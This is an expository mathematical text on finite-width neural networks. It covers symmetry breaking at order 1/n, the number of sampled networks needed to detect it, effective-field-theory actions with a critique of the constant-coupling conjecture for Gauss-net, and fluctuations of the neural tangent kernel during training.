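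Depth does not enlarge this break much. The difference γE[g⁴]/n holds for any number of hidden layers, because the calculation does not assume that the g_j are independent. If the hidden layers have Gaussian weights and ReLU activations, E[g⁴] grows only as 6(1 + 5/n)^(L−1), where L is the number of hidden layers. The part of the excess kurtosis that is the same in all directions grows faster, by about 15/n per layer. For eight layers of 100 neurons and ±1 weights in the last layer, the excess kurtosis is 1.26 along an axis and 1.35 along the diagonal, compared with 1.43 when all weights are Gaussian. The two directions therefore differ by about 7 per cent, compared with a factor of three for one hidden layer.

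Caesar finds the same term in the study of the edge of chaos. For fixed activations in one layer, a neuron's weighted sum in the next has fourth cumulant γσ_w⁴ Σ g_j⁴/n², and averaging this over networks at σ_w² = 1 gives γE[g⁴]/n again. So in a deep network, independent non-Gaussian weights single out the individual neurons of every hidden layer, as well as the outputs. Caesar notes that the term is of order 1/n, like the finite-width corrections. It does not move the infinite-width boundary, but unless the activation function is linear, it changes the constant a in the mean step ln χ + a/n by an amount proportional to γ. The size of this change for tanh is still unknown. The published shift of 7.9/n applies to Gaussian weights, and networks with uniform initial weights probably have a somewhat different one.

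### Two inputs of a network with sign activation

Non-Gaussian weights are not necessary for a break. Take one hidden layer with φ(z) = sign(z), Gaussian weights throughout, and two inputs x₁ and x₂ at right angles to each other. Let s_j and t_j be the signs of neuron j's weighted sums at the two inputs. Because the inputs are orthogonal, s_j and t_j are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outputs are

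f(x₁) = (1/√n) Σ a_j s_j and f(x₂) = (1/√n) Σ a_j t_j.

Each output is exactly standard normal at every width, because φ² = 1. In the infinite-width limit the two outputs are also independent, so their joint distribution is unchanged by rotation.

Now look along the diagonal:

(f(x₁) + f(x₂))/√2 = (1/√n) Σ a_j (s_j + t_j)/√2.

The two signs disagree half the time, and the neuron then contributes nothing. Otherwise it contributes ±√2 a_j. The fourth moment of its contribution is therefore ½ · 4 · 3 = 6 and the fourth cumulant is 6 − 3 = 3, so the diagonal sum has excess kurtosis 3/n. At an angle θ from the first axis the excess kurtosis is 3 sin²(2θ)/n, which is zero along the axes and largest halfway between them. Again, only the eight symmetries of a square are exact.

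This broken symmetry is different from input rotation, which remains an exact symmetry here because the first-layer weights are Gaussian. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees replaces x₁ with the new input (x₁ + x₂)/√2 (for inputs of equal length), and the network's output there is exactly standard normal, as at any other input. The quantity with excess kurtosis 3/n is a sum of two outputs, which differs from the output at the new input because the network is nonlinear. The Gaussian limit is unchanged by both rotating the inputs and mixing the outputs at different inputs, but the finite network keeps only the input rotations in full.

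The missing symmetry has a consequence for prediction. In the limit, observing f(x₁) does not change the distribution of f(x₂). At width n,

E[f(x₂)² | f(x₁) = y] = 1 + (y² − 1)/n,

and this is exact. To see why, note that for given output weights f(x₂)² averages to (1/n) Σ a_j², since the t_j are independent random signs. An observed value y then fixes one combination of the n normal variables a_j s_j. That combination contributes y² to the sum of squares and the remaining n − 1 directions contribute 1 each. With ten neurons, the observation f(x₁) = 3 raises the expected square of f(x₂) from 1 to 1.8. With a thousand neurons it raises it to 1.008.

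The symmetry breaking grows slightly with the number of inputs. For m mutually orthogonal inputs, the sum of the outputs, divided by √m, has excess kurtosis 6(1 − 1/m)/n. For large m this approaches 6/n, the value for a linear network, because the average of many independent signs is nearly Gaussian.

### Two networks with the same limit

The networks in this comparison differ only in their neurons. Each has one hidden layer, standard normal output weights, and first-layer weights that are Gaussian with variance σ_w²/d. One is the cosine network with uniform random phases, whose neurons are √2 cos(w·x + b). The other is the exponential network, Gauss-net, with neurons

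h(x) = exp(w·x + b)/exp(σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/d), with b Gaussian of variance σ_b².

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, designed Gauss-net to obtain a kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs. The denominator does this work. Write s(x) = σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/d for the variance of w·x + b. The average of exp(2(w·x + b)) is exp(2s), so dividing by exp(s) gives every neuron a mean square of 1 at every input. For two inputs the numerators average to

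exp(2σ_b² + σ_w²|x + x′|²/(2d)),

and the denominators multiply to exp(2σ_b² + σ_w²(|x|² + |x′|²)/d). In the quotient the bias terms cancel and the squares combine to

K(x, x′) = exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/(2d)).

This is also the kernel of the cosine network, so the two networks have the same Gaussian limit. Halverson calls this a duality. Their means and covariances are equal at every width, so measuring covariances cannot distinguish them.

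The difference appears in the average product of activations at four inputs. For the exponential network it is

E[h₁h₂h₃h₄] = exp(4σ_b² + (σ_w²/d)(|X|²/2 − |x₁|² − |x₂|² − |x₃|² − |x₄|²)),

where X is the sum of the four inputs. Shifting all four inputs by a vector v multiplies this by exp((σ_w²/d)(2X·v + 4|v|²)) and leaves the three products of kernels unchanged. The fourth cumulant therefore depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. Rotations about the origin are still exact, since the weights are Gaussian and the denominator depends only on |x|.

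At a single input the average product is exp(4s), which gives

excess kurtosis = 3(exp[4(σ_b² + σ_w²|x|²/d)] − 1)/n.

The cosine network's excess kurtosis is 1.5/n at every input. This value and the exponential network's both agree with Halverson's formulas. The table sets σ_w = σ_b = d = 1. Its last column gives the width at which the exponential network's excess kurtosis falls to 0.15, the value for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The cosine network reaches 0.15 at n = 10.

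| Input x | Cosine network | Exponential network | Width for 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5/n | 161/n | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1.5/n | 8,940/n | 60,000 |
| 2 | 1.5/n | 1.5 billion/n | 10 billion |

These prefactors come from rare neurons. The square of an exponential neuron's activation is log-normal, with mean 1 but median exp(−2s), which is 0.018 at x = 1. Half of the mean comes from neurons whose weighted sum exceeds 2s. At x = 1 this threshold is 4, and about one neuron in 430 exceeds it. A network of width 100 has a 79% chance of containing no such neuron. The output variance V averages 0.5 over networks without one, and the other 21% of networks raise the overall average to 1.

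At x = 0 the corresponding threshold is 2, and one neuron in 44 exceeds it, so 90% of networks of width 100 have at least one such neuron. A typical draw of the exponential network therefore looks different at x = 1 than at x = 0, although the variance over all draws is 1 at both. This cannot happen in the cosine network, because no neuron can contribute more than twice the average to V.

### How many networks it takes to see a break

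A simulation that draws M networks and computes the excess kurtosis of their outputs has a standard error of about √(24/M), provided that the outputs are nearly Gaussian. With M = 10,000 this is 0.05. An excess kurtosis of c/n stands out by three standard errors when

M = 216 (n/c)².

Detecting that outputs at width n are not Gaussian takes a number of random networks M that grows as n², because the excess kurtosis of the output shrinks as 1/n and the sampling error of its estimate shrinks as 1/√M. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and no biases, the excess kurtosis is 15/n and M is about n², so 10,000 networks are enough at width 100.

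Detecting a broken rotational symmetry takes more draws because it requires comparing directions. If an axis and a diagonal are measured on the same draws, their errors partly cancel, and the difference between the two measurements has a standard error of 6/√M. With ±1 weights, the difference to detect is 9/n − 3/n = 6/n, so detecting it at three standard errors requires M = 9n². For the sign network, theory gives a value of zero along the axes, so only the diagonal needs measuring.

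| Break | Signal | Networks needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 output weights, ReLU | 6/n | 9n² | 90,000 | 9 million |
| Uniform output weights, ReLU | 3.6/n | 25n² | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Sign activation, orthogonal inputs | 3/n | 24n² | 240,000 | 24 million |

Better statistics can detect the broken symmetries with fewer sampled networks. The average of f₁⁴ − 6f₁²f₂² + f₂⁴ uses both axes and both diagonals, and it is zero for any rotationally symmetric distribution. It requires a third as many samples for networks with ±1 or uniform weights. For the sign network, using the covariance of f(x₁)² and f(x₂)² reduces the number of samples from 24n² to 9n².

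With a million networks, simply comparing an axis with a diagonal would distinguish ±1 weights from Gaussian ones up to a width of about 330. Maiti and colleagues used roughly that many networks to test the exact rotation symmetry of Gaussian weights.

The 2020 experiments by Halverson and colleagues show the same limits. They drew ten million networks, in 100 runs of 100,000, for each of three architectures at each of ten widths from 2 to 1,000. Two-point functions agreed with the kernel at every width. Four-point functions deviated from the Gaussian prediction by an amount that fell as 1/n until, at larger widths, it was smaller than the spread between runs. This matches the estimate for the ReLU network, where the spread between runs is about 1% of the fourth moment and the deviation is 5/n of it, so the two should be equal at a width near 500.

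One of the three architectures was Gauss-net with unit variances, but all the inputs satisfied |x| ≤ 0.01. Over that range, Gauss-net's excess kurtosis changes by only 0.04%, so these simulations could not have shown that translation symmetry fails. The nearly constant couplings that Halverson and colleagues measured for Gauss-net also apply only near the origin.

The number of sampled networks needed to measure the excess kurtosis grows as n² only if we observe nothing but their outputs. If we know the hidden weights, we can compute each network's empirical kernel K̂. With Gaussian output weights, the excess kurtosis of a unit-variance sum u·f is three times the variance of u·K̂u. Measuring that variance from M networks gives a relative error of about √(2/M) at any width. For the sign network, 200 sampled hidden layers are enough to determine the excess kurtosis of 3/n to within about 10%,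 whether n is 100 or 10,000.

Neither shortcut works well for the exponential network away from the origin, because the neurons that contribute much of its fourth moment are too rare. At x = 1, half of E[h⁴] comes from neurons whose weighted sum exceeds 8, and only about one neuron in 130 million has a sum that large. A simulation of 100,000 networks of width 100 draws ten million neurons, so it will most likely contain none of these, and the estimated kurtosis will be far too small. Its standard error will also be misleadingly small. Comparing the typical size of V at the two inputs is a much more reliable way to see this break.

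### When a break of order 1/n is not small

For the ReLU network with non-Gaussian output weights and for the sign network, corrections of order 1/n mostly don't matter when each layer has thousands of neurons. At n = 1,000, ±1 weights give excess kurtosis 0.003 along an axis and 0.009 along the diagonal, and someone who sees only outputs would need millions of networks to detect this. Uniform initial weights, which are common in practice, break the symmetry even less. Treating the outputs of such a network as rotation-symmetric will rarely make a calculation go wrong.

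"Order 1/n" describes only how a correction scales with width. Its size is c/n, where c depends on the architecture, the weight variances and the input. For the exponential network, c is 161 at the origin and 1.5 billion at x = 2, so no practical width makes the correction small there.

The Gaussian limit is also wrong about the bulk of the output distribution, not only about the rare outputs that excess kurtosis weights so heavily. At x = 2, half of the output variance comes from neurons with weighted sums above 10, which only one neuron in 260,000 has. Among networks with n = 1,000, 99.6% have no such neuron, and their output variance at x = 2 averages 0.5, while the translation-symmetric kernel gives 1.

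The Gaussian limit theorem is still true for this network. It guarantees convergence at any fixed set of inputs, but the width needed for a given accuracy can depend on the inputs. If one asks for an excess kurtosis below 0.15, a network of width n satisfies the condition only for inputs with

|x|² < ¼ ln(n/20) − 1,

approximately, at unit variances and d = 1. A million neurons cover the inputs with |x| up to about 1.3, and a billion neurons extend this only to about 1.85. The limit is the same everywhere on the line, while any finite network resembles it only on an interval around the origin that grows extremely slowly.

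The same network has a much smaller excess kurtosis when its variances are smaller. Without biases and with σ_w²|x|²/d = 0.01, the excess kurtosis is 0.12/n, less than a tenth of the cosine network's. Translation is still a symmetry only of the limit, since the excess kurtosis is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but the difference is too small to matter. Knowing that two networks share a symmetric limit is therefore not enough to tell whether a finite one is close to symmetric. That also requires the prefactor of 1/n at the inputs of interest, which for networks with one hidden layer can be computed from a single average over one neuron.

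## Writing the corrections as an effective action

Knowing a network's fourth cumulant at some chosen inputs is useful, but physicists who study wide networks want something more compact: one formula for the density of the whole random function, from which every correlation function follows. They write the density as exp(−S[f]) and call S the action. In the Gaussian limit,

S[f] = ½ ∫∫ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) dx dx′,

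where K⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel, understood as a very large matrix. In particle physics a quadratic action like this describes particles that pass each other without interacting. Higher powers of f describe interactions, and their coefficients, the couplings, set the strength of the interactions.

In 2020, Halverson and colleagues proposed treating a finite network as the Gaussian limit plus a few such powers. This gives an *effective* action, which keeps only the terms needed for the desired accuracy. They modeled the approach on Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay, which described the process with a single four-particle interaction decades before anyone knew its mechanism. One measures a coupling in one experiment and uses it to predict the results of others.

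### The action at one input

At a single input with variance 1, the Hermite-corrected density already contains the answer. Taking minus its logarithm, to first order in the fourth cumulant κ₄, gives

S(y) = (½ + κ₄/4) y² − (κ₄/24) y⁴ + constant.

The quartic coupling is λ = −κ₄/24, or −5/(8n) for the normalised ReLU with one hidden layer. It is negative because the network's outputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The quadratic term also changes slightly to keep the variance at 1.

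The next order adds a term in y⁶ with coefficient −κ₆/720 + κ₄²/72, where κ₆ is the sixth cumulant. Both parts are of order 1/n². For the ReLU, κ₆ = 660/n² and the sextic coupling is about 2.2/n². In general, the coupling of f^(2k) shrinks as n^(1−k), just as the cumulant of order 2k does, so the quartic term is the leading correction for a wide network.

These truncated actions cannot be used to sample the network's output. With the quartic term alone, exp(−S) eventually grows with |y|; at n = 100 the growth starts near |y| = 6.6. Adding the sextic term makes the tails fall off too fast instead. The true density has heavier tails, so its action grows only linearly at large |y|, which no finite sum of even powers can reproduce. Harvey (2026) points out in *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* that, in general, an action rebuilt order by order in 1/n matches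 the network's correlation functions at each order without defining the same probability distribution. In practice, one therefore expands exp(−λy⁴) to first order in λ and averages only over Gaussians.

### How a quartic term changes the four-point function

This expansion needs no field theory. Take a finite set of inputs, write f_a for the output at input a, and suppose that the density is proportional to

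exp(−½ f·Af − Σ λ_a f_a⁴), with the sum over the inputs a,

for some matrix A. Replace the quartic factor by 1 − Σ λ_a f_a⁴. Then, with E₀ for the Gaussian average,

E[f₁f₂f₃f₄] ≈ E₀[f₁f₂f₃f₄] − Σ λ_a (E₀[f₁f₂f₃f₄f_a⁴] − E₀[f₁f₂f₃f₄] E₀[f_a⁴]).

By Isserlis' theorem, the average of eight Gaussian factors is a sum over the 105 ways of pairing them.

- In 9 pairings the four copies of f_a pair only with each other. The subtracted product cancels these.
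- In 72 pairings two copies of f_a pair with each other and the other two connect to f₁, …, f₄. These only change the covariance. Since a network with one hidden layer has covariance K at every width, one chooses A so that the covariance comes out as K, and these terms drop out.
- In the remaining 24 pairings each of f₁, …, f₄ pairs with its own copy of f_a.

What survives is the fourth cumulant:

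κ(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄) = −24 Σ λ_a K₁ₐ K₂ₐ K₃ₐ K₄ₐ.

For a continuous range of inputs, the sum becomes an integral. Physicists draw the formula as four lines that start at the inputs and meet at the point a, which is why they call it an interaction. For a single input with K = 1, the formula reduces to κ₄ = −24λ, as above.

The kernel and the fourth cumulants then determine the six-point function up to corrections of order 1/n². It is the sum of 15 products of three kernel entries and 15 products of one kernel entry with one fourth cumulant.

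The term λ_a f_a⁴ is *local*, meaning it involves one input at a time. The most general quartic term multiplies outputs at four different inputs, with a coupling for each combination. Assuming a local coupling is much stronger than assuming closeness to a Gaussian.

### What symmetry allows

The action S must be unchanged under any symmetry of the function distribution, which rules out many terms. If f and −f are equally likely, S contains no odd powers of f, so Halverson and colleagues drop f³ and f⁵. Their action has only f⁴ and f⁶ terms beyond the quadratic part.

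With two outputs f₁ and f₂ at one input there are five possible quartic terms, from f₁⁴ to f₂⁴. Flipping the sign of one output removes f₁³f₂ and f₁f₂³. Swapping the outputs forces f₁⁴ and f₂⁴ to share a coupling, which leaves two couplings. Rotation symmetry leaves one, multiplying (f₁² + f₂²)². For a ReLU network with Gaussian output weights the quartic part is

−(5/(8n)) (f₁² + f₂²)².

With output weights of ±1, the effective action also has the term +(1/(2n))(f₁⁴ + f₂⁴). This term breaks the rotation symmetry between f₁ and f₂, and the size of its coefficient shows by how much.

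Halverson and colleagues allow the symmetries of the action S to be taken either from the architecture or from the requirement that the finite network share the symmetries of its Gaussian limit. The second option is unsafe, because imposing all of the limit's symmetries would let S depend on f only through the single number f·K⁻¹f, and the ReLU and sign networks violate this at order 1/n. The architecture is the better source, because one can check exactly which transformations the weights absorb.

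### From a symmetric kernel to a constant coupling

If the coupling λ(x) is the same at every input x, the effective action needs only one number to correct the Gaussian limit everywhere. To address whether it is, Halverson and colleagues argue from the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's principle of technical naturalness. Under this principle, a coupling can reasonably be small if setting it to zero restores a symmetry. The electron's mass is the standard example. A massless electron would have an additional symmetry, so corrections to the mass are proportional to the mass itself, and a small mass stays small.

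To apply technical naturalness, they split the coupling into a constant and a varying part, λ(x) = λ̄ + δλ(x). The varying part breaks translation symmetry. If the kernel of the Gaussian limit is translation invariant, setting δλ to zero restores the symmetry, so the principle makes a small δλ reasonable. They conjecture that couplings are constant, or nearly constant, whenever this kernel is translation invariant. They call this a conjecture because technical naturalness is a guiding principle that nobody has proved in general.

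Even if one grants the principle, the argument is incomplete, because naturalness explains why a small coupling stays small when the scale of the description changes, but not why it is small to begin with. In a network, the architecture and the weight distribution fix the coupling, so it cannot be chosen freely.

### Three networks and ten million draws

Halverson and colleagues tested their description on the three architectures from their width experiments, again with ten million random networks per setting. The architectures are the ReLU network, Gauss-net (the exponential network) and Erf-net, whose activation is the error function, a smooth step from −1 to 1. All three have one hidden layer, one input coordinate and one output. They evaluated each network at six inputs, which lay between 0.2 and 1.2 for the ReLU network, between −0.01 and 0.01 for Gauss-net and between 0.002 and 0.012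 for Erf-net. The ReLU network had no biases. The other two had an output bias with variance 1, which is exactly Gaussian and so does not contribute to the quartic term.

Six inputs give 126 choices of four, with repeats allowed. Each choice gives an estimate of λ, which is the measured fourth cumulant divided by −24 times the integral of the product of four kernels. Within each of the three networks, the 126 estimates hardly differed, and their average was used to predict the six-point function.

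The exact moments of these networks can be computed, so we can check how well this should work. The table gives the share of the six-point function that the Gaussian limit accounts for, alone and with the quartic correction added. All six inputs are equal, and for Gauss-net and Erf-net they are at the origin.

| Network | Width | Gaussian limit | With quartic coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 20 | 54% | 94% |
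| Gauss-net | 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| Erf-net | 5 | 96.7% | over 99.9% |

The quartic coupling accounts for most of the correction in all three cases, in line with the simulations. For Gauss-net, Halverson and colleagues found an excellent match and no sign of a remaining error. The exact remainder, 1.9%, is easy to miss because it comes from the sixth cumulant, and half of that comes from neurons so extreme that only about ten occur among the ten billion in the experiment.

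In another test they fitted three models of the quartic term to four-point functions. One has a constant coupling λ₀, one has λ₀ + λ₂x², and one adds a non-local term in f(x)²f(y)². They fitted the couplings with the six inputs scaled by 0.71, then predicted the four-point corrections at the original inputs. The table gives the mean prediction error in per cent. A model with no coupling has an error of 100 per cent.

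| Network | Constant | Position-dependent | With non-local term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-net | 0.0145 | 0.0144 | 0.0156 |
| ReLU | 0.0035 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Erf-net | 0.030 | 0.0042 | 0.037 |

Even the constant coupling is accurate to a few hundredths of a per cent. In the published version, Halverson and colleagues conclude that a single number is enough to correct the Gaussian predictions "to excellent approximation".

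### Testing the conjecture

These errors are suspiciously small. With ten million draws, the sampling error of Gauss-net's four-point function at n = 1,000 is at least 8% of the fourth cumulant, so two independent runs would disagree by about that much, whatever the model. The fitting run and the test run almost certainly used the same random weights, so the errors measure how smoothly the four-point function varies between neighbouring inputs, not how well the couplings predict fresh networks. The fitted constant for Gauss-net, 0.0046 in size, is 14% below the exact value of 0.0053 at that width, about what one would expect from sampling noise.

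A more serious problem for the conjecture is that the Gauss-net inputs lie too close to the origin to reveal a varying coupling, just as they lie too close to reveal the broken translation symmetry. The kernel between any two of them differs from 1 by at most 0.02%, so the 126 choices of inputs are practically identical. Each estimate averages λ(x) over the whole line with the same weights, about exp(−2x²). The estimates would therefore have been just as constant if the coupling had varied enormously with x.

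Erf-net had the same defect and is a useful control, because its coupling also looked constant even though its kernel is not translation invariant. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only translation-invariant kernels, but it means that a constant estimate in this experiment is not evidence of a symmetry.

The ReLU inputs were well spread out, and the result follows from algebra. A bias-free ReLU network with one input coordinate is linear for positive inputs, f(x) = s₊x, so every four-point function of positive inputs is a fixed number times x₁x₂x₃x₄. The kernel is proportional to xx′, so any coupling, constant or varying, local or non-local, also predicts a multiple of x₁x₂x₃x₄. The three fitted models are therefore equivalent at these inputs. The slightly lower error of the last one can only come from the numerical fitting, although Halverson and colleagues read it as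 a sign of non-local structure in the ReLU network.

Gauss-net has a translation-invariant kernel, so a constant coupling would give the same fourth cumulant at every input. The exact cumulant at x = 1 is 56 times the one at x = 0, so the conjecture fails for the network that was meant to illustrate it.

A local action still fails if λ depends on x. At unit variances, the product of the four kernels is exp(−2y²) for four copies of the input 0 and exp(−2)exp(−2y²) for the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, where y is the point at which the lines meet. The cumulant at 1, −1, 1, −1 would therefore be exp(−2), or 13.5%, of the cumulant at the origin for any local coupling. The cumulant at the origin is 22/n, so this predicts about 3/n, but the exact value is 2/n. Gauss-net therefore needs a non-local quartic term even at leading order.

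A correct version of the conjecture is that, if the kernel is translation invariant, the general quartic coupling is translation invariant to leading order exactly when the fourth cumulant is. This holds because the leading-order coupling at four inputs is −1/24 times the fourth cumulant, with the inverse kernel applied to each of its four arguments. The cosine network with random phases meets this condition, but Gauss-net, which has the same kernel, does not. Constraining the non-quadratic terms of the action requires a symmetry of the finite network, since a symmetry of the limit constrains only the quadratic part.

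### Changing the cutoff

For a ReLU network the integral over the meeting point x diverges, because the kernel grows with x. One fix is to integrate only over inputs up to some size Λ, called the cutoff. For greyscale images, Λ would limit the brightness. Real networks have no cutoff, so predictions must not depend on Λ, and the coupling λ has to change with Λ to compensate. The study of how couplings change with such a scale is called renormalisation. Without biases, doubling one input of the ReLU kernel doubles the kernel, so the integral of four kernels grows as Λ^(d+4) and λ must shrink as Λ^(−(d+4)). Physicists call such a coupling *irrelevant*. For d = 1, λ = −12.5/(nΛ⁵). At n = 20 and Λ = 100 this is −6.25 × 10⁻¹¹, which agrees in size with the fitted constant of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ (the fits use the opposite sign convention).

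Halverson and colleagues plotted λ against Λ for d = 1, 2 and 3 and found slopes of about −(d + 4). The agreement is a weak test because each estimate of λ is a measured cumulant divided by a computed integral. The cumulant does not depend on Λ, so the whole slope comes from the integral.

They also use the cutoff to justify leaving out the sextic term, because its coupling shrinks faster, as Λ^(−(d+6)). But the integral that multiplies the coupling grows as Λ^(d+6), so the term's contribution to the six-point function is the same at every cutoff. The term is small because of its factor of 1/n², and at n = 20 its contribution is the missing 6% in the table above.

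*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, from August 2026, extends the renormalisation view. It treats the Gaussian limit as a fixed point, a theory that keeps its form when the scale of description changes, and finite-width terms as perturbations that may grow or shrink as the scale changes. In its simulations of random ReLU networks, the relative error of the empirical kernel falls as n^(−1/2) and varies between pairs of inputs. An average over n neurons ordinarily behaves this way, with or without renormalisation.

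The flow itself is still missing. The paper illustrates it with the equation

dg/dℓ = yg − ag²,

in which a coupling g changes with the scale ℓ and has a second fixed point at g = y/a. No network's weights determine y and a here, and the accompanying phase diagram is a sketch. In physics, changing the scale means averaging over fine detail in space. Text, tables and graphs have no agreed notion of fine detail, and the paper leaves the definition of such averaging for networks to future work. Until someone supplies it, one cannot say whether a given finite-width term is relevant or irrelevant in the physicist's sense.

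### Interactions at infinite width

One need not guess and fit a form for the action if one can compute the cumulants. Demirtas and colleagues build the action from the cumulants order by order, using diagrams whose vertices are the cumulants. At a single input, this gives the quartic and sextic couplings above from κ₄ and κ₆. The method does not assume locality, so it avoids the problem with Gauss-net.

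They also obtain interactions at infinite width, by making the weights depend on each other. A small example shows the mechanism. Take the sign network, whose output f at one input is exactly standard normal at every width. Now multiply the joint density of all the weights by exp(−λf⁴), with λ > 0, and rescale it so that it integrates to 1. The weights are no longer independent, because f involves all of them, and the density of f becomes proportional to

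exp(−y²/2 − λy⁴)

whatever n is. For small λ the excess kurtosis is about −24λ, and it stays there as n goes to infinity. Here the quartic action is an exact density, in contrast to the truncated action of an ordinary finite network.

Demirtas and colleagues do the same for a whole function. They start from a cosine network whose infinite-width limit is the standard non-interacting theory of a single field, and deform the density of its weights so that the action gains an f⁴ term. The result at infinite width is φ⁴ theory, the textbook example of an interacting theory. One attraction of using dependent weights is that n can be arbitrarily large even when interactions are strong. In ordinary networks, strong interactions require a small n, and a narrow network can represent only a limited set of functions.

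Independent weights are easy to draw, which is the main practical advantage of describing a field theory by networks. The φ⁴ network of Demirtas and colleagues may lose this advantage because its weights are not independent, and they leave open whether it is easy to sample.

### How far the analogy with physics goes

The interactions in an ordinary finite network differ from those in particle physics, which are local. In *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, Ferko and Mutchler (2026) note that cutting a network for a non-interacting theory down to finite width often introduces non-local interactions of order 1/n, as Gauss-net does on a smaller scale. They know of no proof that this always happens.

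A statistical field theory describes a quantum theory only if it satisfies *reflection positivity*, a condition on the correlations between points on opposite sides of a mirror plane. Without it, the reconstructed quantum states could have negative probabilities. Harvey proves that if a random function of two or more coordinates has finite variance at every point, a continuous kernel, and exact symmetry under translations, rotations and reflections, then reflection positivity forces the kernel to be constant. The cosine network with Gaussian weights has all of these properties but its kernel varies, so it is not a quantum field theory at any width. Harvey also proves that cosine networks with a single input coordinate violate reflection positivity at every finite width.

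The exact symmetries that make the cosine network convenient thus help rule out a quantum interpretation. This does not affect the effective action, because computing couplings and correlation functions requires only Gaussian averages, not reflection positivity.

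## One network against the average of many

The cosine network with random phases has a translation-symmetric distribution at every width. Almost every function drawn from it is still asymmetric, because its peaks and troughs are in particular places and shifting the input moves them.

In standard scaling, making a network wider does not make its function symmetric. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an input x with |x|² = d, and Rx, the same input rotated by 90 degrees. At every width, the outputs f(x) and f(Rx) each have variance 1 and their covariance is 1/π, so their difference has standard deviation √(2 − 2/π), about 1.17.

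### What width changes in a single network

Width changes the empirical kernel of a single network. The kernel's entry at one input, V = K̂(x, x), is the variance of the output when the hidden layer is fixed. In a network with many outputs, V is roughly the average of the squared outputs, so one can estimate it from a single draw of the network.

For the normalised ReLU, V has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Its values at x and Rx are uncorrelated, so their difference has mean 0 and standard deviation √(10/n). The table compares these fluctuations with the excess kurtosis of the distribution over all networks.

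| Width n | Standard deviation of V | Standard deviation of the gap between x and Rx | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 32% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 10% | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 3% | 0.0015 |

At n = 100, about one network in five gives one of the two inputs an output variance at least 1.5 times the other's. The rotation is still an exact symmetry of the distribution, because networks that give x the larger variance are exactly as common as networks that give Rx the larger variance.

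The fluctuations in one network shrink as 1/√n. Positive and negative fluctuations cancel in the average over networks, so the corrections to the distribution scale as their squares and shrink faster, as 1/n. In the sign network with 100 neurons and two inputs at right angles, for example, one hidden layer may give the normalised sum of the two outputs a variance of 1.1 and their normalised difference a variance of 0.9, while another gives the reverse.

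A similar second-order effect applies to the scale of the weights. Caesar notes that keeping the typical size of a signal constant from layer to layer requires a weight variance larger than the infinite-width value by order 1/n. For a ReLU network with n = 100, σ_w² has to rise from 1 to about 1.025.

### The neural tangent kernel

Gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount proportional to the derivative of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs x_i. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

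df(x)/dt = −η Σ Θ̂(x, x_i) ∂loss/∂f(x_i), with the sum over the training inputs,

where η is the learning rate and

Θ̂(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ_a)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_a), with the sum over all weights θ_a.

This sum is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x.

For one hidden layer it has a simple form. Suppose that training acts on standard normal weights and that the factors 1/√n and 1/√d stay outside them as fixed constants. Then

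Θ̂(x, x′) = K̂(x, x′) + (x·x′/d) (1/n) Σ a_j² φ′(w_j·x) φ′(w_j·x′).

The tangent kernel is the sum of the empirical kernel, which comes from the output weights, and a second term from the hidden weights. In the limit of infinite width, both terms converge to their averages and the tangent kernel stays constant during training. At finite width, the tangent kernel is random at the start and changes as the weights move.

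The average tangent kernel has the same input symmetries as the function distribution. As before, rotating the input is equivalent to rotating the first-layer weights. The kernel is a sum of products of derivatives with respect to the weights, and this sum is the same whether we differentiate with respect to the original or the rotated weights. So Θ̂(Rx, Rx′) in one network equals Θ̂(x, x′) in the network with rotated weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the two networks are equally likely, so the average kernel is unchanged by the rotation at every width. The kernel of a single finite-width network generally does change, because the two networks have different weights.

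For the normalised ReLU with |x|² = d, Θ̂(x, x) has mean 2 and variance 12/n, so its relative standard deviation is √(3/n). Its values at x and Rx differ by about √(5/n) in relative terms. If a typical network of width 100 were trained on an example alone or on its rotated copy alone, the initial learning speeds would therefore differ by about 22%.

### How the fluctuations affect training

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations*, follow these differences through training. They use mean-field scaling with a prefactor 1/(γn), where γ sets how strongly the hidden layers adapt to the data. They find, at a physics level of rigour, that kernels and predictions differ between networks by order 1/√n, and that their averages over networks differ from the infinite-width values by order 1/n.

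The simplest case is γ close to 0, where the hidden layers stay fixed and the tangent kernel keeps its random initial value. Train on a single example with target y, and subtract the initial function so that the output starts at zero. With learning rate 1 and squared loss, the remaining error is y·exp(−Θ̂t). Write Θ̂ = Θ + δ, where Θ is the infinite-width value and δ a small random deviation with variance κ/n. To first order the error is y·exp(−Θt)(1 − δt), so its variance over networks is

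(κ/n) y² t² exp(−2Θt).

The variance starts at zero, rises while some networks learn faster than others, and falls again as all of them fit the example. For the ReLU network above, Θ = 2 and κ = 12. The standard deviation of the error peaks at t = 1/2, where it is 0.64/√n times the target, or 6.4% at n = 100, and the average error is 37% of the target. With several examples, a differential equation describes how the errors affect one another. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 500 ReLU networks with 100 neurons on ten random points and found close agreement with the equation's predictions.

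When the hidden layers adapt, the kernel fluctuations affect the errors, which in turn affect the kernel. In simulations of 1,000 tanh networks with 256 neurons and one training example, the variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero. The variance of the prediction at a test input stayed positive but ended lower for larger γ. The random differences that enter the kernel directly grow with γ, but their coupling to the errors during training more than offsets this growth.

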